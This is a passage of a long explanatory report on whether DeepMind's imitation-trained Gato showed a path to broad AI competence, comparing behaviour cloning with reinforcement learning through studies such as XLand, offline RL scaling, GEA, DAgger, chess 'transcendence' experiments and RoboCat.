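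One commenter thought DeepMind was fairly unlikely to build a Gato scaled up 10 times, but gave such a model an 80% chance of doing its tasks reasonably well. The commenter was 95% confident that nobody would build a 100-times version and 99.9% confident that nobody would build a 1,000-times version, because producing the data would be too difficult, and thought developers would instead need a derived method that got its data differently. If a 1,000-times version were built, the commenter gave it a 50% chance of being able to extend its skills, or at least adapt quickly, to almost any problem of the length it had trained on. The reader who had asked the question largely agreed. This reader's rough median estimate was that Gato would need to be scaled up 1,000 times to reach general intelligence limited only by the length of its training tasks.

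In the summer of 2022, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Gato could be scaled up massively and that the company was "in the middle of doing that". By December 2026 DeepMind had not published or released a larger Gato, and RoboCat, its successor for robot arms, was about the same size as the original.

As far as anyone outside DeepMind can tell, the commenter was therefore right about the 100-times and 1,000-times versions. The forecast that developers would find their data elsewhere was more impressive. Vision-language-action models learn first from images and text, which are plentiful on the web, and need recorded actions only for a later stage of training. Yu and colleagues' ScaleVLA has more than 450 times as many parameters as Gato, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because its builders reached that size through the kind of change in method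 that the commenter had said would be necessary.

The predictions about what a bigger Gato could do remain unresolved because nobody released such a model. They include the two that matter most to the argument for emergent agents, the even odds on broad adaptation and the guess that a factor of 1,000 might be enough. The lack of a release does not show that a bigger Gato would have failed. DeepMind may have decided that language models were a better use of its computers, and developers who could start from a network that already contained a great deal of knowledge about the world had little reason to collect demonstrations of 60,000 tasks to test the predictions.

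## Whether reward-driven training was the wrong path to broad competence

De Freitas and his critics argued about how far imitation could go. The claim that reward-driven training was the wrong path is also a claim about reinforcement learning (RL), so evidence about imitation cannot settle it alone. The argument from Gato goes roughly as follows:

1. Gato is broad, since one network performs hundreds of tasks of very different kinds.
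2. Its loss contains no reward.
3. Agents trained on reward had been narrow, or had needed enormous amounts of practice.
4. So reward-driven training is not the path to broad competence.

Hardly anyone seems to have concluded in writing from Gato that reward-driven training was the wrong path to broad competence. The idea seems to have circulated more as an impression than a worked-out argument, and readers who noticed the missing reward tended to treat it as a caveat. One commenter on *A Generalist Agent New DeepMind Publication* contrasted Gato with MuZero and OpenAI Five, which had learned their games by trial and error. The commenter thought it unclear whether Gato could have reached superhuman play that way, or could learn a new task without expert examples. In another forum thread, *Gato as the dawn of early AGI*, a reader called imitating many narrow models "perhaps the least satisfying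 way to get to a general agent". The same reader half expected Gato to reach human level with the addition of Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method in DeepMind's board-game programs. Adding this search would reintroduce the pursuit of a goal.

The case against reward-driven training depends mainly on the premise that it produced narrow agents. DQN was narrow because its developers trained each network on one game, and Decision Transformer, which learned by imitation, was narrow for the same reason. Any network trained on a single task will be narrow, so a fair test of RL would use it to train one network on many tasks at once.

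In 2022 there was some evidence that reward-driven training was the wrong path to broad competence. Rusu and colleagues' multi-game DQN had performed poorly, and PopArt had needed careful engineering to handle rewards that differed in scale between games. Imitation avoids this problem because a recorded move in Pong counts as much in the loss as one in Breakout, however many points each game awards. But reinforcement learning may only need better engineering to train well on many tasks.

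### LeCun's case against reward

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had an argument that did not depend on Gato, in which he compares learning to a cake. In the version in Dawid and LeCun's *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), written up from his 2022 lectures, the cake itself is *self-supervised learning*, in which a system predicts hidden parts of its input from the visible parts. Each sample supplies millions of bits of information. Supervised learning is the icing, with 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and RL is the cherry, with a few bits for some samples.

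Suppose that in Breakout the ball hits a brick once every 50 steps. Whether a point arrives at a given step then carries about 0.14 bits of information, because points are rare. A demonstrator's choice among four joystick moves can carry up to 2 bits, about fourteen times as much, and the next screen has thousands of pixels to predict. A learner that uses only the score has to play for a very long time to collect as much information as the recordings contain.

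LeCun's cake analogy ranks training methods by how much information each sample gives the model, with self-supervised prediction as the cake, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. Gato's control training belongs with the icing. Its loss left out the observations, so at each robot timestep it learned to predict only five motor commands. Each command had 1,024 possible values, so the five together supplied at most 50 bits. Someone who accepts LeCun's argument has a reason to prefer Gato's training to RL, but a stronger reason to prefer a system that predicts what its cameras will see.

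Counting bits ignores how useful each bit is. Most of the information in a video of a street describes details a driver doesn't need, such as leaves and reflections. Dawid and LeCun concede that decisions usually require only the details relevant to the task. A reward carries very little information, but all of it is about the task.

LeCun's point that RL needs a lot of practice is harder to answer. Dawid and LeCun write that RL works well in games because a computer can play them many times in parallel, while real actions take time and may be dangerous. A person learns to drive in about twenty hours, mostly without crashing, because they can already predict how cars behave on roads. An RL agent that starts from nothing has to learn by trial and error, which includes steering into walls.

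*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes his alternative, a system that learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how the world will change, mainly by watching. To choose an action, an *actor* module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the result, and a *cost* module scores it. The actor then adjusts its proposal and tries again before the system acts. In ordinary RL, the environment supplies the reward and the agent cannot see how it was calculated, so the agent has to estimate from many trials whether a slightly different action would have earned a higher reward. LeCun's cost module is part of the system, which can use calculus to work out how to change the action to get a better score.

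The system LeCun proposes still has an objective and picks its actions to meet it. He wants to rely less on reward for learning, but he keeps something very like reward to direct behaviour. Gato has no such component. LeCun's argument therefore gives little support to the hope that pure imitation would lead to broad competence, or that broad competence could be reached without goal-seeking systems.

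LeCun also thought scaling was necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI, because researchers still lacked basic concepts. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reports his reply, posted three days after de Freitas declared the game over. LeCun saw models like Gato as some progress, but wrote, "We have a number of obstacles to clear, and we don't know how."

The position paper gives two reasons. The first is that models that predict tokens suit text, where they can assign a probability to every word in a vocabulary, but not video, where nobody can list every possible next frame. Gato avoided this difficulty by not predicting images. The second is that such models can reason only in very limited ways, and that giving them a goal on the fly is "essentially impossible". This second reason is now much less convincing, because language models accept goals in plain words and reason through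 long problems. However, their developers achieved this partly by training them on reward, which is hard to reconcile with both parts of LeCun's position. In a May 2025 interview that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he still said that scaling up language models alone would not reach human-level AI.

### What "Reward is enough" claims

A year before Gato, four DeepMind researchers published nearly the opposite view. *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) hypothesised that every ability we associate with intelligence can arise from pursuing one goal, earning as much reward as possible. For example, a squirrel that acts to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. On this view, nobody has to train each ability separately, because an animal in a complicated world needs all of them to eat.

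"Reward Is Enough" argues that the choice of reward hardly matters because the complexity comes from the environment. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might start by learning to tell pebbles apart, and end up understanding tides, persuading people to help and founding a company to collect pebbles. The best evidence in the paper is AlphaZero, which was rewarded only at the end of a game of Go, with +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that signal it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier programmers had treated as separate problems.

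Silver and colleagues also conjectured that a powerful enough RL agent in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence in practice, but they offered no guarantee about how much experience it would need. LeCun replied in the position paper that model-free RL, which learns without predicting the world, is extremely wasteful of trials. He argued that if the agent instead learns a world model by predicting observations, prediction trains most of its parameters and reward plays "a relatively minor role".

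Silver and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that an agent may predict its observations, or watch other agents, as a means to more reward later. So both sides could end up building a machine with a learned world model and an objective, and part of their disagreement is over which component is more responsible for the machine's competence. They still differ in practice, because LeCun expects a system to learn most of what it knows before it acts, while Silver and colleagues expect the important learning to happen as it acts.

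Other critics thought the hypothesis too vague to test. A reply in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its authors repeated the claim instead of supporting it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argued that maximising reward does not explain learning, language or imitation, among other abilities. The complaint about vagueness is fair to the broad hypothesis, because one can describe almost any useful ability as helping some creature get something it wants. The conjecture about RL agents is easier to refute, since someone could build the agent and find that it fails.

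Silver and colleagues also argued in the paper against Gato's kind of training. They wrote that recorded data can only be enough for problems that the data already largely solves. For example, a huge dataset of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They added that prediction alone provides no principle for choosing actions. Gato avoids this second objection because its recordings contain actions that other agents had already chosen well. The first objection still applies, and nothing in Gato's results suggests that it could solve a problem like the harvester from such data.

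### Reward-trained agents on unfamiliar tasks

Reward-driven training had already produced agents with broad abilities when Gato appeared. Ten months earlier, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) had described DeepMind's XLand, which generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. Each player sees the world in the first person and receives a description of its own goal.

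The goals are built from simple conditions, such as being near a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. A goal offers one or more options, each of which requires several conditions to hold together. If φᵢⱼ is 1 when condition j of option i holds and 0 otherwise, the reward in state s is

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

The player receives a reward of 1 at every timestep in which all the conditions of at least one option are met, and 0 otherwise. Hide and seek needs only one condition for each side. The seeker gets reward while it can see the hider, and the hider gets reward while the seeker can't see it. Because the generator can combine conditions, worlds and opponents almost without limit, DeepMind could train agents on about 700,000 different games and still keep many others for testing.

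With no further training, the final agent scored some reward on every test level that a person could solve, and it played versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never encountered. Scoring some reward is a low bar, since an agent may need to satisfy its goal only briefly. More impressively, when the agent was stuck, it tried moving objects around until the goal was satisfied, and then stopped. Reward-driven training had given it something like the ability to learn by trying, which critics had complained that Gato lacked.

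Fine-tuning also worked. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for 100 million steps on a new task, and it often improved drastically on tasks where an agent trained from scratch failed completely. This took about half an hour of computing because a simulator can run many episodes in parallel. But a 900-step XLand episode lasts two minutes in real time, so 100 million steps amount to about five months of continuous play. A single robot arm could not run those episodes in parallel, so LeCun's complaint about the number of trials stands.

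XLand does not show that plain RL suffices, either. Stooke and colleagues found that RL on a fixed set of training tasks failed. They had to keep generating new tasks suited to the agents' current abilities, and they trained successive generations of agents, each starting by distilling the previous one. Distillation is a form of imitation, so even DeepMind's prominent example of reward-driven training relied partly on imitation. All of XLand's tasks also share the same kind of body, controls and physics, and its agent could not caption a photograph or play Atari. Gato covered far more kinds of task, though the XLand agent was far better at handling new tasks of the kind it had trained on.

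DeepMind went further in January 2023 with AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Each task in an expanded version of XLand had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent got several attempts at the same task, and a transformer memory carried over what it had seen from one attempt to the next. Training rewarded the total across attempts, so the agent gained by using the early ones to discover the rules. With its weights frozen, AdA then learned unfamiliar tasks within a handful of attempts, about as quickly as people did. AdA thus acquired from reward the in-context learning that Gwern thought a model like Gato might acquire by imitation.

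### The half of the experiment that Gato left out

Gato's results are not enough to tell whether reward-driven training was the wrong path to broad competence, because Reed and colleagues did not compare imitation with RL. To do so, they would have had to train a second network of the same size on the same tasks, using reward. They had no reason to, since they chose supervised training for simplicity and were not trying to show that it was better.

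However good Gato is, it cannot refute "Reward is enough", because that hypothesis concerns what reward can produce. A broadly competent imitator would show that reward is unnecessary during an agent's own training, but reward could still be sufficient. Similarly, the agents in XLand and AdA made progress with reward, but this does not prove that imitation could not have done the same.

The Gato paper includes some results for RL, and they favor reward-driven training. On Atari, Gato fell well short of the RL agents it had learned to imitate, though the comparison is unfair to Gato because each of those agents had only one game to learn. Reed and colleagues suggested offline RL and a larger network as ways to close the gap, so they probably didn't think they had shown that reward-driven training was the wrong path.

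### The same recordings, with and without reward

Several groups ran versions of the missing comparison between imitation and RL. The earliest, *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, came out in the same month as Gato and gave some support to the case against RL. It trained networks of up to 200 million parameters on recordings of DQN agents at various stages of learning. Return-conditioned imitation beat RL, though it still took reward as an input.

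Offline RL had lost to return-conditioned imitation mostly because it was badly set up, and within months the ranking changed. In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (2022), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues trained single networks of up to 80 million parameters on 40 Atari games. They used a deeper network than usual, kept its internal features at a steady scale, and had it predict a distribution of possible returns instead of one number. With these changes, offline RL improved with size about as reliably as imitation did, and scored higher. Its advantage was largest on weak data. In one test, a network trained on 400 million steps of mediocre play, averaging 51% of human level, came close to human performance.

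*Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (2024) reports the test closest to Gato's setting. Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind, some of whom had worked on Gato, trained large transformer-like models on 132 control tasks, using recordings that mixed expert and poor behaviour. They used an *actor-critic* method, which trains one part of a system to act and another, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow. Offline RL outperformed strong behaviour-cloning models, and its performance rose with size along a curve similar to that of supervised learning. The method can also shift gradually from cloning towards RL, so a developer need not choose only one. These results are evidence against reading Gato's scaling curve as a special advantage of imitation.

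All three projects learned from fixed recordings. For RL in which the agent also acts, the most detailed comparison comes from Apple and Georgia Tech. Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024), in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, began with a pretrained image-and-text model of 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 2.2 million successful episodes, which came from people, hand-written programs and RL agents, and covered robot arms, household robots, video games and phone apps. They then continued training it with online RL in three of these domains, for 100 million steps in total. The loss in this second stage was

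L = L_RL + 0.1 · L_imitation

The small imitation term kept the model training on the original demonstrations so that it would not forget the other domains. The resulting model is called the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA). The figures below are success rates, except Procgen's, which is a percentage of expert performance.

| Test | Imitation only | Imitation, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat Pick (a household robot picks up objects) | 60.5 | 82.5 |
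| LangR (a household robot follows long instructions) | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| Procgen (generated arcade games) | 36.1 | 44.0 |
| All other tests, with no RL of their own | 69.5 | 70.5 |

RL more than tripled the score on LangR. Szot and colleagues explain such gains by noting that every demonstration was a success, so the model had rarely seen anyone recover from a mistake. Errors in behaviour cloning compound, so they should be worst on long tasks, which may be why LangR gained the most.

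The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of RL, because the RL version also got an extra day of training and more experience in the simulators. A smaller experiment on Habitat Pick, using a model of half a billion parameters, helps to separate these factors. Online RL raised the model's success rate from 57% to 83%. Training it to imitate 10,000 of its own successful attempts made it worse, as did applying offline RL to 10,000 of its attempts, including failures. More simulator data was evidently not enough by itself, although 10,000 episodes may be far less than online RL had to work with. The poor offline RL result is also a reason for caution about the optimistic conclusions of the previous two papers.

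Imitation did well on several tests. GEA succeeded on 94.7% of attempts at Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, using demonstrations from a hand-written program, and on 90% at CALVIN's simulated table-top tasks, using demonstrations from people. It had no RL training on either. On Habitat Place, where the robot puts objects down, GEA reached 93.5% with no RL on that task, close to the 95.5% of an RL specialist with access to the simulator's exact state, though practice at picking things up may have helped. Imitation seems to do well where the demonstrations are good and the test situations resemble them, and it is often the only choice where nobody has a simulator or a usable measure of success. But on ManiSkill, another set of robot-arm tasks, GEA reached 13.6%, compared with 47.8% for an earlier specialist trained with imitation and then RL.

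RL still depended on imitation in these experiments. When Szot and colleagues skipped the demonstrations and applied online RL directly to the image-and-text model, it never caught up with the version trained only by imitation. An untrained robot in a kitchen almost never picks up the right object, so it gets almost no reward to learn from, while one that already succeeds half the time gets plenty. After imitation, the RL stage was fairly short, taking about a day on 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, half as long as the imitation stage.

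Nearly all of GEA's breadth came from prediction. In the half-billion-parameter version, starting from random weights instead of a pretrained model cut success on Habitat Pick from 57% to 9%, and on CALVIN from 48% to zero. Imitating demonstrations from every domain beat imitating those from one domain on all five tests the researchers tried, a better result for broad training than any from Gato. RL improved performance in the domains where the agent practised and barely changed it elsewhere. This is the best evidence against reward-driven training in any of these experiments. But GEA's RL stage covered only three domains, while XLand's agents practised on 700,000 games, so the small effect elsewhere may be due more to the narrow range of practice than to reward.

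## Whether an imitator can exceed its demonstrators

RL helped GEA most on long tasks, where a clone's mistakes have the most time to accumulate. How good a pure imitator can become depends on how those mistakes add up and how good its demonstrators were. Both arguments from Gato hold only if neither factor seriously limits the imitator.

### How one wrong move spoils an episode

Take a cloned policy that picks a wrong action with probability ε at each of T steps. In the worst case, one wrong action ruins the rest of the episode, as when a robot arm knocks the red block off the table. A first mistake at step t then costs all the remaining steps. While ε is small, the chance that the first mistake falls on any given step is about ε, so

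expected loss ≈ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

Gato's stacking episodes last 400 steps. If the clone makes a mistake once every 10,000 steps and can't recover, it loses 0.0001 × 400² / 2 = 8 steps per episode on average. About 96% of episodes contain no mistake, and the other 4% lose half their steps on average. If the arm could repair each mistake at once, it would lose 0.0001 × 400 = 0.04 steps per episode.

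*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss can grow this way, with the square of the episode's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the bound as εT², twice the estimate above. It also cites an example from sequence prediction whose formula gives 7.8 mistakes for the same numbers, so the worst case is not just theoretical. For larger error rates the loss levels off, because a clone can't lose more than the whole episode. A clone that errs once in 400 steps would lose about 148 of those steps on average.

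Of Gato's domains, Sokoban comes closest to this worst case, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. In Breakout, a player who misses the ball loses a life, but the game goes on. Most slips in block stacking leave the block within reach, so the arm can try again if the network has learned how.

### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

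A clone often hasn't learned how to recover, because good demonstrations contain few recoveries. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new clone on all of it, and repeat.

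After enough rounds, at least one of the clones has an expected loss at most about uTε higher than the demonstrator's. Here T is the number of steps in an episode, ε is the clones' error rate in the situations they reach themselves, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the demonstrator can always recover within five steps, u is about 5, and the bound on the extra loss now grows in proportion to T. With ε = 0.0001, a 400-step episode then loses at most about 0.2 steps instead of 8.

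If even the demonstrator couldn't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. This is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) could prove that querying the demonstrator is no better than plain cloning in the worst case. DAgger would help little with a Sokoban box already stuck in a corner, though it might teach the clone to avoid the corner. Still, in tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game, with a person as the demonstrator, and at Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator.

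DAgger uses no reward, but it needs interaction and a demonstrator who is still available. DeepMind could have met both conditions on most of Gato's simulated tasks, since an RL agent or the BabyAI program can easily label any number of situations. Labeling is much harder for people, who find it natural to steer a robot arm through a whole movement but not to supply the right command for one moment in a movement they aren't controlling.

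Gato may still have learned something about recovering from mistakes, because Reed and colleagues' filter kept episodes that fell somewhat short of the expert's standard. Many of those probably contain a mistake followed by a recovery.

### When longer episodes stop mattering

The quadratic bound treats the error rate as fixed, but longer episodes also contain more steps to learn from. If the number of recorded episodes stays the same and each one doubles in length from 400 to 800 steps, the clone has twice as many examples of the same skill, and its error rate might halve from 0.0001 to 0.00005. Its expected loss would then be 0.00005 × 640,000 / 2 = 16 steps, or 2% of the episode, the same share as before.

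Theorists proved this idea in 2024. According to Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, cloning with the log loss, which Gato uses, can remove the penalty for long episodes entirely. The strongest version of the result assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, that the demonstrator chooses its actions consistently using only what the clone can also see, and that the total reward at stake does not grow with the length of the episode. It also assumes that the clone can match the demonstrator's actions exactly, which is realistic when there are only a few to choose from. In experiments on the Atari game Beam Rider and a simulated walking body, clones did no worse relative to their demonstrators as episodes got longer.

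Among Gato's domains, Atari, Procgen and Sokoban fit these assumptions best because each has a small set of possible actions. BabyAI also has a small set, but its demonstrator can use information about the level that Gato never receives.

For long tasks with discrete actions, compounding error is therefore a weaker objection to imitation than the 2010 bound suggests. But the proof applies only to the task the demonstrators performed. On an unfamiliar task, the clone's error rate may be high from the first step, and longer recordings of the old task may not lower it.

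### Why robots are harder to imitate

Robot arms and simulated bodies take continuous commands. An imitator can match a demonstrator's joint speed to three decimal places and still never match it exactly, so proofs that rely on counting exact matches do not apply.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that on some continuous tasks, the clone's error when it acts exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows like 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps the factor is about 130. Over the 400 steps of a stacking episode it would be about 300 million, but the error the proof guarantees levels off well before that, at a limit that depends on how sharply the policy can change.

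This is surprising because the tasks look easy. The demonstrator is smooth and consistent, and the system is stable, so the effect of any disturbance dies away by itself. The proof uses two such systems that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings. Each has its own demonstrator, whose corrections steady that system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would be a poor imitation. A clone that scores well on the recordings will therefore destabilise one of the systems, and its small errors will then grow. In a simulation of such a task, sending random commands or none at all eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

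The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to commands. It also covers only policies that are smooth, respond only to the current state, and add the same kind of randomness in every state. Gato only partly fits these conditions. On the real robot, it acted on a single timestep with no memory, but it outputs a separate probability for each of 1,024 bins, so it can divide probability between two very different commands.

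The bins don't stop small errors from growing. Each bin is about 0.002 wide on a scale from −1 to 1, so rounding can shift a command by up to 0.001. If an error of that size grew by 5% a step, it would reach 1 after 142 steps, or about seven seconds of stacking. Real stacking is evidently more forgiving than this worst case, since Gato stacked unfamiliar shapes about half the time.

Developers can avoid the theorem's result by breaking one of its assumptions. They can have the robot carry out its commands in chunks, so that it can't overreact at every step. They can also use a *diffusion policy*, which produces a command by gradually removing noise from a random one and can represent several distinct options. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and adding chunks helped further. Even plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover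 a wide enough spread of situations. The exploratory moves of an RL agent that is still learning may supply some of that spread, so Gato's Control Suite data may be easier to imitate than a perfect performance.

Imitation is harder still in unstable systems, such as a walking body, which falls over if it stops correcting itself. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method that learns from expert recordings alone can keep errors in such systems from growing exponentially.

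The lower bounds apply to offline RL as well as to cloning, so labelling the recordings with reward doesn't remove the problem. Interaction does help, and DAgger uses it without reward. Compounding error is therefore a good argument against learning only from fixed recordings, but a poor argument for using reward.

### Imitating only the best episodes

A clone that never drifted off course could outperform its demonstrators in several ways. One is to filter the demonstrations, as Reed and colleagues did. A player who averages 50 points has some games of 80, and a network that learns only from those may average well over 50. Filtering worked even on the random moves in Chen and colleagues' key-and-door puzzle. Conditioning on a high return works in much the same way. The version of Gato that outperformed the agent supplying its stacking episodes was fine-tuned with return conditioning.

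Both methods can fail when high scores come from luck. Suppose a safe move always earns 5 points, while a gamble earns 10 points a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. Every recording with a score of 10 contains the gamble. A network that learns only from those recordings, or that receives 10 as its target score, will gamble every time and average 2 points. Offline RL can avoid this because it estimates an action's average result, including its failures.

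Filtering and return conditioning also depend on the recordings containing good episodes. The Gato project's Atari specialist, for example, scored below human level only on games where its demonstrators did too. A developer could condition the network on a higher score than any in the recordings, but it would have no example of how to reach that score.

### Averaging away mistakes

A network trained on the games of many mediocre players can also play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from a database of about a billion played on the chess site Lichess. They trained each network only on games by players below some maximum rating. It learned to predict the text of the game, without the board or the players' ratings as input. They then rated each network on 300 games against Stockfish, a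 leading chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

Chess networks trained only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, or no higher than 1300, reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, but only at a low *temperature*, a setting that makes a network choose its most probable moves more often. Suppose that in some position every player has a 40% chance of choosing the best move and a 10% chance of choosing each of six bad ones. A perfect imitator that samples from these probabilities also chooses the best move 40% of the time. Temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 0.5, the best move's probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%, and it approaches 100% as τ approaches zero.

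Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, an imitator can't beat its best demonstrator without lowering the sampling temperature. It reproduces the average of the demonstrators' choices, so its reward is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote. For the network trained on chess players rated up to 1000, this raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a small number of positions, probably those where individual players blunder in different ways.

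Choosing the most probable move does not correct a mistake that most players make. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. The moves in the 1500 dataset were measurably less varied, which supports this explanation.

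Gato's Atari data came from one agent per game, so there were not several demonstrators to average over in any game. But the proof also covers a single demonstrator that sometimes acts at random, as many RL agents do on purpose while they explore. An imitator can remove those random moves and still share every weakness the agent showed consistently.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this averaging *skill denoising* and distinguish it from two other ways to surpass the demonstrators. *Skill selection* means following whichever demonstrator is best in the current situation, such as one player in openings and another in endgames. *Skill generalisation* means combining different demonstrators' knowledge to do something none of them could do alone. Generalisation matters most for Gato, but Gato's results on unfamiliar tasks gave only limited evidence of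 it.

### Copying a search program

If the best available demonstrator is too slow to use, a network can learn to approximate its conclusions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, equivalent to about 24 years of computing on one machine. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes how they trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. The transformer scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without looking any further ahead.

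The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, far above most of the players whose games supplied the positions, but it remained weaker than Stockfish. The ratings below come from a tournament between programs and are not comparable with the Lichess rating.

| Player | Looks ahead during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
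| Stockfish 16, as used for the evaluations | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, learned from games against itself. Its network was stronger than the transformer even without search, though differences in design and input make the comparison rough. The transformer also had some help from Stockfish, which chose its move when all of its top moves looked winning, because it tended to switch between plans in those positions.

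Ruoss and colleagues call their network's play against humans "grandmaster level". Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the evidence comes mostly from fast online games. The result is still impressive for a system that never searches, but Ruoss and colleagues think the method is unlikely to do much better than the program it copies.

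What the network imitated also mattered. In a smaller version of the experiment, a network that learned only Stockfish's best move solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one that learned the value of every move. Most of that gap seems to come from the amount of data, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves to evaluate but only one best move. Like the weaker network, Gato learned from single recorded actions.

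### Where new behaviour comes from

Filtering and return conditioning select from the recorded behaviour, and voting reduces its errors. Copying a search program lets the network reach the program's conclusions with less computation. None of these methods can evaluate a move that no demonstrator considered. The network might still produce such a move, by chance or by combining familiar skills, but without a test of the result, training would not make it more likely to repeat the move.

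An imitator can keep improving if its demonstrator improves too. AlphaZero's network learns by imitation, predicting the moves that its own search prefers. The search then uses the improved network, which makes the search stronger and gives the network better moves to copy. The new knowledge comes from trying out moves under the rules of chess and from the results of finished games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, starting from the rules alone, beat Stockfish, which was already stronger than any human player, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

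Adding RL does not guarantee that an imitator will find new solutions, however. Miłosz and colleagues began with the strongest chess network that plays without search, a version of Leela's that had learned by imitating a search. They trained it further with RL through self-play. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the right move was already its second choice. RL made many of these moves the first choice but recovered no solution to which the imitator had given less than about a 5% probability. This was partly because Miłosz and colleagues penalised the network for abandoning moves that the imitator favoured, and 2,000 steps is a short run. But the result suggests that a little RL after imitation mostly raises the probability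 of good moves that were already among the imitator's likely choices.

### A Gato trained only on people

If people had replaced all the RL agents that produced Gato's training data, the network could still have beaten the average human on many Atari games, because good players do so and a filter would favour their episodes. It would probably not have reached the scores that only an RL agent had achieved. For the simulated bodies with missing limbs, it would have had almost nothing to imitate.

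Human demonstrations of block stacking would have been expensive but feasible to collect. At the rate Reed and colleagues recorded their human demonstrations, replacing the 387,000 simulated stacking episodes in Gato's data would take about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. People also correct their mistakes as they go, which would give the network some examples of recovery.

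A network trained only by imitation could be very useful even if it never beat the best person at anything. Nobody is expert at hundreds of unrelated tasks, so matching a good practitioner at each would make it broader than any human. The limit set by its demonstrators is therefore a weak objection to the idea that imitation can produce broad competence. It is a much stronger objection to the idea that AI can do without reward altogether, because some of the most valuable uses of AI involve things nobody can demonstrate. A Gato trained on every experiment that chemists had recorded might become a capable laboratory assistant, but to find a reaction that none of them had thought of, it would have to try things and learn from the results.

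## Imitation-trained generalists in robotics and games after Gato

After Gato, several groups built similar models trained on human demonstrations, though usually only for robots or only for video games. Most of these systems had no RL agents to copy, so they are better evidence than Gato of how far imitation can go without reward. DeepMind's own successor for robot arms, RoboCat, learned from both human demonstrations and RL agents.

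### RoboCat and its own recordings

In 2023, Bousmalis and colleagues built RoboCat, which had Gato's size and design but was not trained on Atari, captions or chat. They trained it on 240 variations of table-top tasks such as stacking, lifting and inserting. RL agents provided demonstrations, mainly in simulation, and people operating the arms by remote control provided most of the real-world demonstrations.

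A user gives RoboCat a task by showing it a picture of the finished job. This also lets the network learn from failures, because the training program can use the last frame of any episode as its goal picture. For example, if the robot tries to put an apple in a bowl but leaves it on the table, the episode can serve as a demonstration of putting an apple on the table.

Training still needed a measure of success, although the loss contained no reward. People watched episodes and marked when, if ever, the robot had completed the task. Bousmalis and colleagues trained classifiers on these labels to identify successful episodes, which they could then pair with goal images from other successes at the same task.

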